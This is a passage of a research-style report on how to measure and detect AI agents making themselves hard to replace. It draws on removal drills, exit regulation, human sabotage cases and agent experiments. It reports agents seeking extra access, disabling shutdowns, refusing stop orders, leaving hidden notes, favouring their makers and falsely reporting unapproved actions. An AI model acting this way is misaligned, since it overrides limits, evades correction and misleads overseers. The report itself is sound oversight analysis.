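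In the delivery network, the prohibited effect is a delivery into a closed region. The figures below are invented and use a risk ceiling of 1 percent and a service floor of 90 percent of deliveries elsewhere.

| Intervention | Risk | Service | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, at the start | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after the agents learn | 40% | 97% | No |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |
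| Check authorisation at every dispatch | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |

Once the agents send stored routes over repaired links, the supervisor can still withhold routes, but this no longer stops the deliveries. Routine monitoring would not reveal this because deliveries are faster than ever, so the supervisor finds out only by trying to close a region.

The last row of the table shows Han and Boyle's remedy. The vehicle dispatch system accepts a request only if it carries a current authorisation for that region, so old routes are no use on their own. If engineers add and test this check *before* the agents learn to get around the first control, the feasible set is never empty.

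Whether the billing company's reliance on the agent is reversible depends on what the managers want to prevent. If they want to stop the agent from changing prices without approval, an engineer could probably block that in an afternoon while the invoices continue. If they want the agent out of billing altogether, with 95 percent of invoices still on time, no plan is feasible unless the budget allows nine months, so the company is locked in. Whoever sets the ceiling, floor and budget therefore strongly influences the result, and Han and Boyle want that responsibility to have a named owner.

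The risk figure is also hard to obtain, because nobody can test every way agents might adapt. Incomplete records add to the difficulty. If nobody logged that one agent had passed its dispatch authority to another, the authorisation check might still work, but the supervisor could not show that it did. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

### Removal drills

A removal drill can measure reversibility without much of this theory. It measures the time needed to restore service, the share of service lost in the meantime, and the cost.

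Suppose the billing company hands 300 of its 3,000 customers to a rival agent for 30 days. The current agent keeps producing invoices for them without sending them, in case the drill goes badly. The rival bills 40 percent of these customers correctly for the first 10 days, 80 percent for the next 15 and all of them after that. Staff spend 400 hours helping, at $60 an hour.

- Time to restore service: 25 days
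- Share of service lost: (10 × 60% + 15 × 20%)/30 = 30 percent
- Staff cost: $24,000

The company needs all three. If the rival had produced no correct invoices until day 25, the restoration time would have been the same, but the company would have lost 83 percent of the service. The Pentagon's removal of Claude provided a time of about eight months but no measurement of the service lost.

Scaling up the result is difficult. Moving all 3,000 customers wouldn't cost ten times as much as moving 300, because staff would need to learn the shared code only once. But a small drill can miss the hardest cases. If the company picks its 300 customers at random, there is a 23 percent chance that none of the fourteen with the unwritten rounding promise will be among them, so it should deliberately include unusual contracts.

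A drill with plenty of notice and the old agent on standby will also understate the effects of a sudden loss. Staff learn from the exercise, which lowers the replacement cost they are measuring. That is good for the company, but a company that drills often will measure a lower cost than one that has never tried, even if their agents behaved identically.

A restoration time is of little use without a deadline to compare it with. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study AI companies that use agents on their own code. Their definition includes a deadline, since they count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. A restoration time of nine months may be acceptable when the reason for switching is a rival's lower price, but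 it is far too long if the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts.

Somebody must also have the authority to reduce an agent's role. Carlucci and colleagues examined public safety documents and found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could shrink it. Companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

Han and Boyle propose a more controlled drill. Researchers would copy a group of agents from the same starting history, let each copy keep different memories and delegate work differently, then give every copy the same restriction. Comparing what gets past the restriction and how much of the service still works would help identify which habits make a system hard to restrict. A company could also run this drill on copies before risking a live service.

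### What financial regulators already require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to prepare for something close to a removal drill for technology they buy from outside suppliers. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh the alternatives. It must then have an exit strategy for leaving without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming the service to its clients.

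The firm has to write the exit plan down, test it and review it periodically. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the firm switches suppliers or brings the work in-house. A more detailed EU regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires the plan to be realistic and to allow for an unexpected end to the contract.

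The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's bank supervisor, sets out similar expectations in *SS2/21* (2021). It pays particular attention to stressed exits, in which a firm has to leave a supplier that has failed or become insolvent. Escode, which sells services in this area, says in *How to meet PRA regulations when outsourcing IT* that firms should plan for such an exit before they outsource anything important, and test the plan once the arrangement is running. According to UK Finance's *PRA SS2/21* (2022), continuity plans must also keep important services within the firm's impact tolerances, the most disruption it has decided it can accept. An impact tolerance is much like Han and Boyle's service floor, but usually has a time limit.

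These requirements apply regardless of how the supplier became hard to replace. DORA does mention intent in its rules on fines. If a supplier that regulators have designated as critical fails to comply with information requests or inspections, the regulators consider whether the failure was intentional or negligent when they set the fine.

The rules are a limited measure of reversibility. DORA doesn't set a maximum exit time or loss of service, so two banks could both comply while facing very different replacement costs. The rules also concern outside suppliers, so a bank that ran an open-weight model on its own computers might have no supplier to leave, yet still depend heavily on the agent it had built.

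The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, sets time limits for switching providers. It covers cloud computing and similar services in all industries, and would probably cover many agents that customers use through the cloud. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. The provider must also let customers take their data with them. As adopted, the Act abolishes switching charges from 12 January 2027, though it exempts services built mainly for one customer from that ban and some other duties.

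The Act would help the billing company get its records out on time. But even if the provider hands over every file within 30 days, the company may still face months of relearning and an audit. The legal deadline measures only how quickly the provider hands over the files, and the customer may need much longer before it can work without the provider.

### The same reading at both companies

At the second billing company, the agent chose obscure designs to make itself harder to replace. Switching there also takes nine months. Relative reachability depends only on the current state and the baseline, so if those are the same at both companies, the result is too. Attainable utility preservation also depends on the agent's action, but not on its reason for acting. An exit plan would list the same work at both companies, and a drill would record the same delay.

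If the second agent also resisted its removal, for example by using a spare password during the drill, Han and Boyle's risk figure would be higher at that company. But the delivery network's repair agents also defeated a restriction, just by mending a link they were supposed to mend. And an agent that had entrenched itself entirely through the design could cooperate fully with the drill and still be just as hard to replace.

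A bank needs a working exit plan whether its lock-in results from legitimate work or from entrenchment, so its supervisor does not need to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for a rule that halts training, because part of the argument for halting is that the agent's conduct reveals a fault in the method that trained it.

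## What gave deliberate entrenchment away among people and firms

Courts and investigators have sometimes had to decide whether a person or company became hard to replace on purpose. Several of these cases involve people who, like the billing agent, wrote code or ran a network. Economists have also worked out what this behaviour should look like in a company's accounts.

### Managers who invest in their own indispensability

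In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argued that managers can protect their own jobs by putting too much of a company's money into assets that are worth more under their control than under anyone else's. For example, a chief executive who knows railways might upgrade the railway when the shareholders would gain more from a dividend. A secretary can similarly protect their job by creating a filing system that nobody else understands.

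In simplified form, the firm's value before the manager's pay is

V = a·B(I) − p·I

The investment in the manager's speciality is I, its price per unit is p and the manager's skill is a. The profit per unit of skill is B(I), which rises more and more slowly as the investment grows. The best available replacement has a lower skill with the same assets, r, and nobody can resell the assets.

By the time the board negotiates the manager's pay, the firm has already spent the money, so the board compares only what the assets would earn under each of the two managers. The difference is (a − r)·B(I), which grows with every further unit of investment. The manager can claim part of this difference as pay, and a manager who owns few of the shares bears little of the investment's cost.

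Suppose a is 10, r is 8, p is 1 and B(I) is 2√I, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The manager owns 20 percent of the shares and can claim a quarter of the gap.

| | Best for the firm | Best for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100m | $144m |
| Firm's value before the manager's pay | $100m | $96m |
| Manager's advantage over a replacement | $40m | $48m |
| Manager's pay | $10m | $12m |

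The extra $44 million of investment reduces the firm's value by $4 million and raises the manager's pay by $2 million. The manager's shares lose a fifth of that $6 million, or $1.2 million, so the manager still gains $0.8 million overall.

In this model, the sign of entrenchment is manager-specific investment beyond what the firm's value justifies, here the last $44 million. A perfectly loyal manager would still have invested $100 million and ended up $40 million ahead of any replacement, so most of the dependence is innocent even at the firm with the self-serving manager. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even though such investments also entrench the manager.

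They add that a board may easily see that an investment has made the firm more dependent on its manager but be unsure whether it was a good one. The billing company's chief engineer is in the same position. Estimating the nine months is easy, but working out which design would have served the company best is not.

The model also predicts that managers will leave too many of the firm's agreements unwritten. A written contract with a key employee keeps its value after the manager leaves, whereas a promise that rests on the manager's reputation may not. An inspector therefore has some reason to care about missing records, though people also avoid paperwork because they find it tedious.

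Shleifer and Vishny could not rule out the simpler explanation that managers invest in railways because they like railways. They thought this explanation would be extremely difficult to reject with evidence, since it amounts to saying that managers like whatever they are seen doing. An agent's preference for custom code raises the same difficulty, because training could have produced that preference without producing any tendency to avoid replacement.

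### Spreadsheets that failed on schedule

David Tinley, a contractor, designed programs for Siemens in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. From about 2014 to May 2016 he planted logic bombs in them, hidden code that made them malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and called Tinley in for repairs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (2019).

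The programs were reportedly spreadsheets for managing orders. Siemens saw unreliable software that one person could repair, which also describes many spreadsheets that nobody has sabotaged. SecurityWeek reports that the spreadsheets failed in May 2016 while Tinley was out of town, so he gave the staff the password. The staff unlocked the spreadsheets and found the logic bombs.

Tinley's trip in effect tested, by accident, what would happen if he were removed. The evidence had been in the files for up to two years, but the staff could not read it without the password. He pleaded guilty in 2019, so no jury had to infer his intent. He was sentenced to six months in prison and paid Siemens $42,000 in restitution, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

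### A kill switch with its author's initials

Davis Lu had worked since 2007 as a software developer at a company that The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. A 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his system access. By August 2019 he had added code that crashed servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He had also written a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide.

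The crashes were visible earlier, but servers crash for many reasons. The kill switch did nothing while Lu's account was active, so nobody could have detected it by watching the service. Reading the code might have exposed it, because Lu had named the switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts.

Investigators also found that he had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, and that he had deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

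Lu's code tied the harm to his own removal far more directly than Tinley's did. But it made little sense as a way to keep his job, because a threat deters an employer only if the employer knows about it, and Lu kept the code secret. It looks more like revenge prepared in advance than entrenchment, so such evidence can prove malice without proving that the person was trying to stay.

### The trains that would not start

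In 2021 the Polish railway operator Koleje Dolnośląskie hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul eleven Impuls trains made by Newag. After the work, SPS could not start the trains. The operator sent them back to Newag, which fixed the fault for an additional payment, according to RollingStock World. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but no such system appeared in 20,000 pages of documentation, RAILTARGET reports.

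SPS, facing penalties for the delay, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to examine the software. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes the code they found, which locked a train under particular conditions. Some conditions were met when GPS placed the train at an independent workshop, and another when the train had stood still for more than 21 days. One train locked itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

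A missing software licence could well explain why a workshop cannot restart a train, but not why a lock would depend on the train being at a competitor's address. Before anyone read the code, the licence was the ordinary explanation. In its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?", 2025), Newag says that the operator never bought a licence for the control software and chose SPS on price alone. Newag also says that the competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it regarded the matter as a civil dispute about access.

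Newag denies installing such locks. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It has also suggested that others tampered with the software. But as Woźniak points out, Newag states in its own lawsuit against Dragon Sector and SPS that the researchers installed no modified software.

The researchers' analysis showed what the code did but not who put it there. Prosecutors in Kraków opened an investigation and had charged nobody by June 2024, according to RMF24's *Unieruchomienie pociągów Newagu. Prokuratura bada sprawę*. They planned to consult a scientific institution about how the trains were built and when the software was introduced, according to an official reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. In March 2026 Newag still denied the accusation and was seeking more than 11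 million złoty in two lawsuits, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

At the billing company, the commit history would normally show who added each line, unless engineers had committed the agent's work under their own names. It would take longer to find out why the agent added a line.

### An administrator who kept the passwords

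Terry Childs built and ran FiberWAN, the network that connected San Francisco's city departments. In July 2008 his managers told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords, and he gave them incorrect ones. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it for twelve days, until Childs gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom from jail.

Some of the evidence in *People v. Childs* (2013) suggested entrenchment. The California Court of Appeal recounted that Childs had disabled the usual way of recovering a lost password on some devices. He had also kept settings in memory that would be erased if the power went off, so an outsider who restarted a device to force a way in risked losing the settings.

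Childs said he was protecting the network from people who were not competent to run it, and that security rules forbade sharing passwords with them. Each of his measures can help protect a network. Disabling password recovery, for example, stops an intruder who gets into an equipment room. The city had also let him alone control the core of its network, so much of its dependence on him was visible long before the confrontation.

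A jury convicted him in 2010, and he received a four-year sentence. The charge required only that he had knowingly, and without permission, denied computer services to an authorised user. His refusal was enough to prove that, so the jurors did not have to decide whether he cared more about the network or about his position, and his motive remained in dispute.

### Two years of useful maintenance

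XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent patches, most of them apparently useful. Other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, urged the program's overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor, a concealed way into other people's computers. Part of it was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packages people downloaded but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally look. In late March Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and found the backdoor before most Linux systems had received it.

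Jia Tan was trying to become trusted, not hard to replace, so this was power-seeking without much lock-in. The case still shows the risk of judging an agent by its record. A reviewer who examined the first two years would have seen a patient volunteer rescuing a neglected project, and many honest maintainers fit that description.

### What antitrust courts ask

Competition law draws a similar distinction between companies. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court considered a group of alarm companies with 87 percent of the national market for monitored alarm services. It held that a monopoly is unlawful only if the company wilfully acquired or maintained its power. Growth that is "a consequence of a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is lawful. Historic accident would cover the lucky early lead in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Neither a market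 share of 87 percent nor a replacement time of nine months is therefore enough to establish whether entrenchment was deliberate.

Courts then need a way to recognise wilful conduct. Gregory Werden, an economist at the US Justice Department, defended one in *Identifying Exclusionary Conduct Under Section 2* (2006). Under his "no economic sense" test, conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense for the company apart from its tendency to reduce competition. A court can apply this test without determining what anyone intended, by asking whether the conduct would have been expected to be profitable without the gain from weaker competition.

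The test can be adapted to entrenchment. If G is the ordinary benefit of a design, K its cost and E the gain from becoming harder to remove, the design is suspect when

G − K < 0 < G + E − K

Tinley's logic bombs were clearly deliberate entrenchment. They took effort to write and gave Siemens nothing, so only the repair work they generated could make them worth writing for him.

Mixed motives are a bigger problem for the test. Suppose a custom design costs the billing company $5,000 and prevents $6,000 of errors, but also makes the agent far harder to replace. The design passes the test however large E is. The economist Steven Salop, also in 2006, objected that tests of this kind excuse conduct that brings a company a small legitimate profit and does consumers much greater harm. He preferred to ask how the conduct affects consumers overall.

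An inspector could make the test stricter by comparing the custom design with the best alternative instead of with doing nothing. If a plain design would have cost $1,000 and prevented $5,500 of errors, its net benefit would be $4,500, compared with $1,000 for the custom one. The agent or its developer would then have to explain why it gave up $3,500 by choosing the custom design. This test is close to Shleifer and Vishny's marker and has the same weakness, because someone must estimate the value of a design that was never built.

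In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court used a procedure that works better when motives are mixed. The government first had to show that a practice harmed competition. Microsoft could then offer a legitimate reason for the practice, and the government could rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. The judges said they focused mainly on effects and used evidence of intent only to help them understand likely effects.

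Three of the practices concerned the way Microsoft had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into the Windows operating system:

- Microsoft left the browser out of the Windows tool for removing programs. It gave the court no adequate reason, and the court found the practice unlawful.
- It put browser code in the same files as essential Windows code, so deleting those files would cripple the computer. It made only general claims about the benefits of integration, and the court found this unlawful too.
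- Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft gave specific technical reasons, such as a help system that needed functions the rival browser Netscape Navigator lacked. The government did not rebut them, and the court found no liability.

The ruling on the mixed files is the closest legal precedent for an agent's entangled code. The court said judges should be very sceptical of claims that a product's design harms competition, but it condemned a design that made removal destructive when the company could not say specifically what the design was for.

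The billing company could ask for reasons in the same way, starting with the parts of the pipeline hardest to replace. It would need to test the answers, because a language model can produce a plausible technical reason for almost any design. An engineer could build the plain version of one component and see whether the claimed benefit disappears.

### Four candidate markers

The cases and the economic model suggest four kinds of evidence, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

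| Marker | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Excess specificity | The manager's last $44 million; Microsoft's mixed files | The custom version works better, or its author is used to building that way |
| Concealment | Tinley's logic bombs; the xz test data | Companies protect trade secrets, passwords prevent accidental edits, and nobody asked for documentation |
| Harm tied to the actor's own removal | Lu's kill switch | Necessary jobs were running under an account that someone closed |
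| Obstruction of handover | Childs's false passwords | The actor doubts that the recipient has authority or can be trusted with access |

Excess specificity is the weakest marker because it depends on an estimate of what a neutral designer would have built. An agent with limited skill will also write needlessly peculiar code. A dozen peculiar choices are somewhat more suspicious if they all make the agent harder to replace than if some make it easier, though a general preference for custom code would also produce that pattern.

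How strongly concealment suggests deliberate entrenchment depends on what the actor hid and from whom. Putting a password on a spreadsheet is normal, but disguising executable code as test data is very hard to explain innocently. An omission is weaker evidence than a false statement.

Removing a person or an agent often causes harm, usually without anyone having intended it. If someone revokes the billing agent's credentials, the invoices stop because the work is no longer being done. Lu's switch checked for his absence and then stopped his colleagues from logging in, even though their access was unrelated to his job. An inspector can test for this on a copy of the system by closing the agent's account while another account takes over all of its tasks. Any harm that remains needs another explanation, which might be a forgotten password in an old script or a condition that checks for the agent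 by name.

Obstruction is visible only when someone attempts a handover. It is most telling after a person with clear authority has asked for the handover and provided a safe way to comply. Childs later gave the passwords to the mayor, which is consistent with his claim that he distrusted the other people asking, but he may have done so because he had spent more than a week in jail.

All of these cases became public because something broke or slowed down, or because someone refused a request. An employee who keeps records in a way that only they can follow will rarely face an investigation, so court cases are poor evidence of how common that behaviour is. The agent at the second billing company resembles that employee. It planted no kill switch and may never have refused a request or told a lie, so its obscure designs may be the only outward evidence. Its session logs could still show why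 it chose those designs, as Lu's search history helped show his intent, if the agent recorded its real reasons and the company kept the logs.

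## Experiments on what agents choose

A tester can start many copies of an AI agent from the same files and instructions, change one fact, and count how often the agent's choice changes. The tester then needs to rely less on the agent's own account of its reasons. This can't be done with a person such as Terry Childs, because nobody can repeat July 2008 with one fact changed to see whether he would have given the mayor the passwords straight away.

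### Intention as a difference between runs

For this to work, the tester needs a definition of intention based on choices instead of feelings. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers one. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action if it had made no difference to that outcome.

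*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI systems. Suppose an agent chooses action A over action B. It intended a particular outcome of A if B would have been just as good for the agent had B also been guaranteed to produce that outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. The loss of the car was a foreseen side effect, since he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. Likewise, a billing agent could know that its custom code will be hard to replace, even if it didn't write the code for that reason.

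The definition also covers steps towards a goal, as with a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee. The robot intends to stay on, because it would not need to resist if something else guaranteed that it would stay on. An agent could therefore entrench itself deliberately without valuing its own survival, because it has to keep running to keep sending invoices.

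Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern's definition of intention can imply that an agent intends something it does not believe it can influence. Their own definition avoids this by depending on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that didn't realize custom code would make it harder to replace cannot have written the code for that purpose.

They also give a purely behavioural version, which is the one a tester can use. It matches the agent's real reasons only if the agent always finds the best action and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. Language models do not meet that standard, since a harmless change of wording can alter what they do. A tester therefore needs many runs, including some where only an irrelevant detail changes.

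### A test for the billing agent

A proposed experiment would apply the definition to the two billing companies. The tester would ask an agent to add a new type of contract and offer it two designs that work equally well. One is plain, and the other is custom, so only its author could easily maintain it.

A tester can tell some copies of the agent that they will maintain the code and others that a successor will. An honest agent might also choose differently in the two cases, because it makes sense to write more plainly for a stranger. To separate this motive from a desire to entrench itself, the tester can also vary whether the agent's future depends on what it builds. The percentages below are invented and give the share of runs in which each kind of agent picks the custom design.

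| What the agent knows | Likes custom code | Considers the next reader | Wants to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will stay, whatever it builds | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| The company will decide later and will consider the cost of switching | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| A successor will take over next month, whatever it builds | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The considerate agent and the entrenching agent both write plainer code for a successor, so a tester who compared only the last two rows couldn't distinguish them. They differ in the first two rows. When its future becomes uncertain, the considerate agent writes plainer code because a stranger may have to read it, while the entrenching agent writes more custom code because this could now keep it from being replaced. The agent that simply likes custom code doesn't change what it writes. Detecting a difference as large as 60 versus 45 percent would take roughly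 170 runs in each condition, which is feasible for a single design choice.

Mixed motives are harder to detect. If a custom design also saves more in errors than it costs, as in the earlier example, an agent that wants to stay would still choose it even if its place were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by considering several outcomes together. If the plain design becomes just as good for the agent only when it guarantees both the error savings and the agent's place, the agent intended both.

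The proposed experiment avoids the problem by making the two designs equally useful. It can therefore show that an agent is willing to make itself harder to replace, but not that it did so deliberately in any particular piece of old code, because an agent with no interest in staying might have written the same code.

The agent also has to believe what the tester tells it. If it doubts the promise that it will stay, it still has a reason to protect its position, so the first two rows will look more alike than they should.

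### How often agents take more than they need

Published tests have mostly looked for more visible behaviour, such as taking extra access or resisting shutdown. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux server: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Each run was a single conversation containing ten maintenance tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks.

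Every task had an honest solution but also gave the agent a chance to take something extra. For example, while setting up secure remote logins, an agent could add its own key to the administrator's account, which would let it log back in later. An AI judge read the agent's commands and written reasoning and flagged anything the task did not require.

The judge tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues used human reviews to correct its counts. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 percent of tasks for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five models fell between 0.28 and 1.54 percent. In a separate check, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and ignore attempts to stop it, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This showed that the judge could detect blatant power-seeking, but did not test whether it would flag a needlessly obscure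 design.

A model can also have a low rate because it gave up early. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually abandoned a difficult task after four or five turns, and it completed no more than 43 percent of its tasks in any condition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate is probably an overestimate, because it seems to include errors that looked like an agent expanding its own role. The agent could see the names of the tasks still to come. After finishing one task, it sometimes picked another name from the list, invented the missing instructions and started work. On one occasion, it installed software and wrote a program that nobody had asked for. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, in which a model treats invented information as real, but they did not separate those cases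 from the rest.

### Working to stay, and refusing to stop

Two of the four conditions in *SysAdmin* included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. Comparing these with the other two conditions comes close to the counterfactual test, because the tasks were otherwise the same. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to fix earlier failures much more often under the threat, and wrote "I'm at 69%. Let me try to fix some previously failed tasks". This is good evidence that it intended to avoid termination.

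But it pursued that aim by doing more of the assigned work, said so openly, and never escalated its privileges or hid its actions. An employee who works harder to avoid dismissal isn't entrenching themselves, so a tester has to check how an agent tries to stay as well as whether it tries. Across all seven models, the threat did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when only the threat was present and 14 of 700 in the ordinary condition, too few to establish a difference in either direction.

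The team also sent some agents a security alert telling them to abandon their task. The alert contained a code that the agents' original instructions had told them to trust. Opus 4.6 still rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs, sometimes demanding a signed message instead. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking.

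Childs gave much the same defence, that the people asking had no right to the passwords. The agents also had some grounds for suspicion, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers couldn't send Claude a system message, the more trusted kind, in the middle of a conversation. Rerunning the experiment with the same order sent through a channel the agent trusts could help to show whether its doubts were genuine. They probably were if the agent obeys, and probably weren't if it finds a new objection each time.

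### Taking a shortcut because it works

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the agents' circumstances more systematically. It tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of credits for its cloud services. The agent can scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included disabling a scheduled shutdown and using an account with higher priority.

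Each task had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The other 29 came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models.

Blocking the approved procedure had by far the largest effect on whether agents took the shortcut. They did so in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it could not succeed, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference.

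Two further versions tested the agents' reasons more directly. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped complete the task in only one. Agents almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, and they did so 7.6 points less often than when it helped. An agent that valued extra money or access for its own sake would have had little reason to decline the useless shortcut. The agents apparently intended to finish the task, and in most cases they turned to the shortcut only after trying the approved procedure.

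Simple remedies also helped. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran three of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did instead stating the specific rule in the prompt or giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck. The samples are small, but a company could easily try the same remedies before concluding that its agent seeks power.

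Of the seven tasks, the one most similar to the billing agent's work is answering customer support tickets. The agent must pass anything relevant to the next day through an approved handover queue. The shortcut is to leave hidden notes for its own future sessions. A human colleague or a successor would not know the notes existed.

The paper's main results don't include a separate count for this task. Three other tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so this task and three more account for the remaining 13. In one of those 13, Kimi K2.6 stopped the support-desk program so that the handover tool would fall back to working locally. Even hidden notes would not prove entrenchment, because an agent might write them just to serve customers better the next day. A version of the task in which a successor takes over the next morning could test this, because an agent that cared about the customers would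 want the successor to find the notes.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved", and Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled a shutdown program, restored its schedule and then reported that it had avoided bypassing such controls. A false statement like this would count heavily against a human employee but is weaker evidence against an agent, because language models also make false statements when they have nothing to gain. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat these false reports as proof of deliberate deception.

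An older study, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), found far higher rates. It offered models a safe tool and a forbidden one while increasing the pressure on them, for example through deadlines or shortages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sought power in 5.56 percent of tasks in *SysAdmin*, scored 79.0 percent on *PropensityBench*'s measure of how often a model chooses the forbidden tool.

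The two studies measured different behaviour, but the gap between their results is also consistent with agents choosing a forbidden tool more often when the safe one fails, because the safe tool in *PropensityBench* always returned an error. The rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose the forbidden tool also rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave that tool a harmless name but left its function and the warnings about it unchanged. A model therefore has no single rate of power-seeking that an inspector could apply to a billing system.

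### Newer models

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some of them.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, on tasks that reproduce situations in which agents had previously overstepped. Many of the unauthorised actions, such as posting a reply on a forum, give the agent no lasting power. For both reasons, the rate doesn't show that newer models seek power more often.

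Innocent-looking overreach was still common in the results. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when their environment contained planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not assign agents to ask.

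The software connecting GPT-5.6 Sol to its tools also affected how often it overstepped. It did so in about 14 percent of runs with two of the programs and in 18.9 percent with the third. A company that wants to know how its agent behaves therefore has to test the whole system, including the model's instructions and tools.

### Whether agents favour their makers

Lock-in can also benefit the agent's developer. If the billing agent stores invoices with its developer's cloud service and sends messages through another of the developer's products, the company using the agent may find it hard to leave the developer even after replacing the agent.

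In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming scenarios for which several providers offer comparable services. They counted how often a model chose services from its own maker or a close partner, then subtracted how often three models with no such ties chose the same provider. The subtraction corrects for services that every model chooses often.

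Of ten models with ties to a provider, six showed a clear bias when they answered a single prompt. The largest bias was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points, and all seven models tested this way favoured their own provider to some extent. The study included no Anthropic model.

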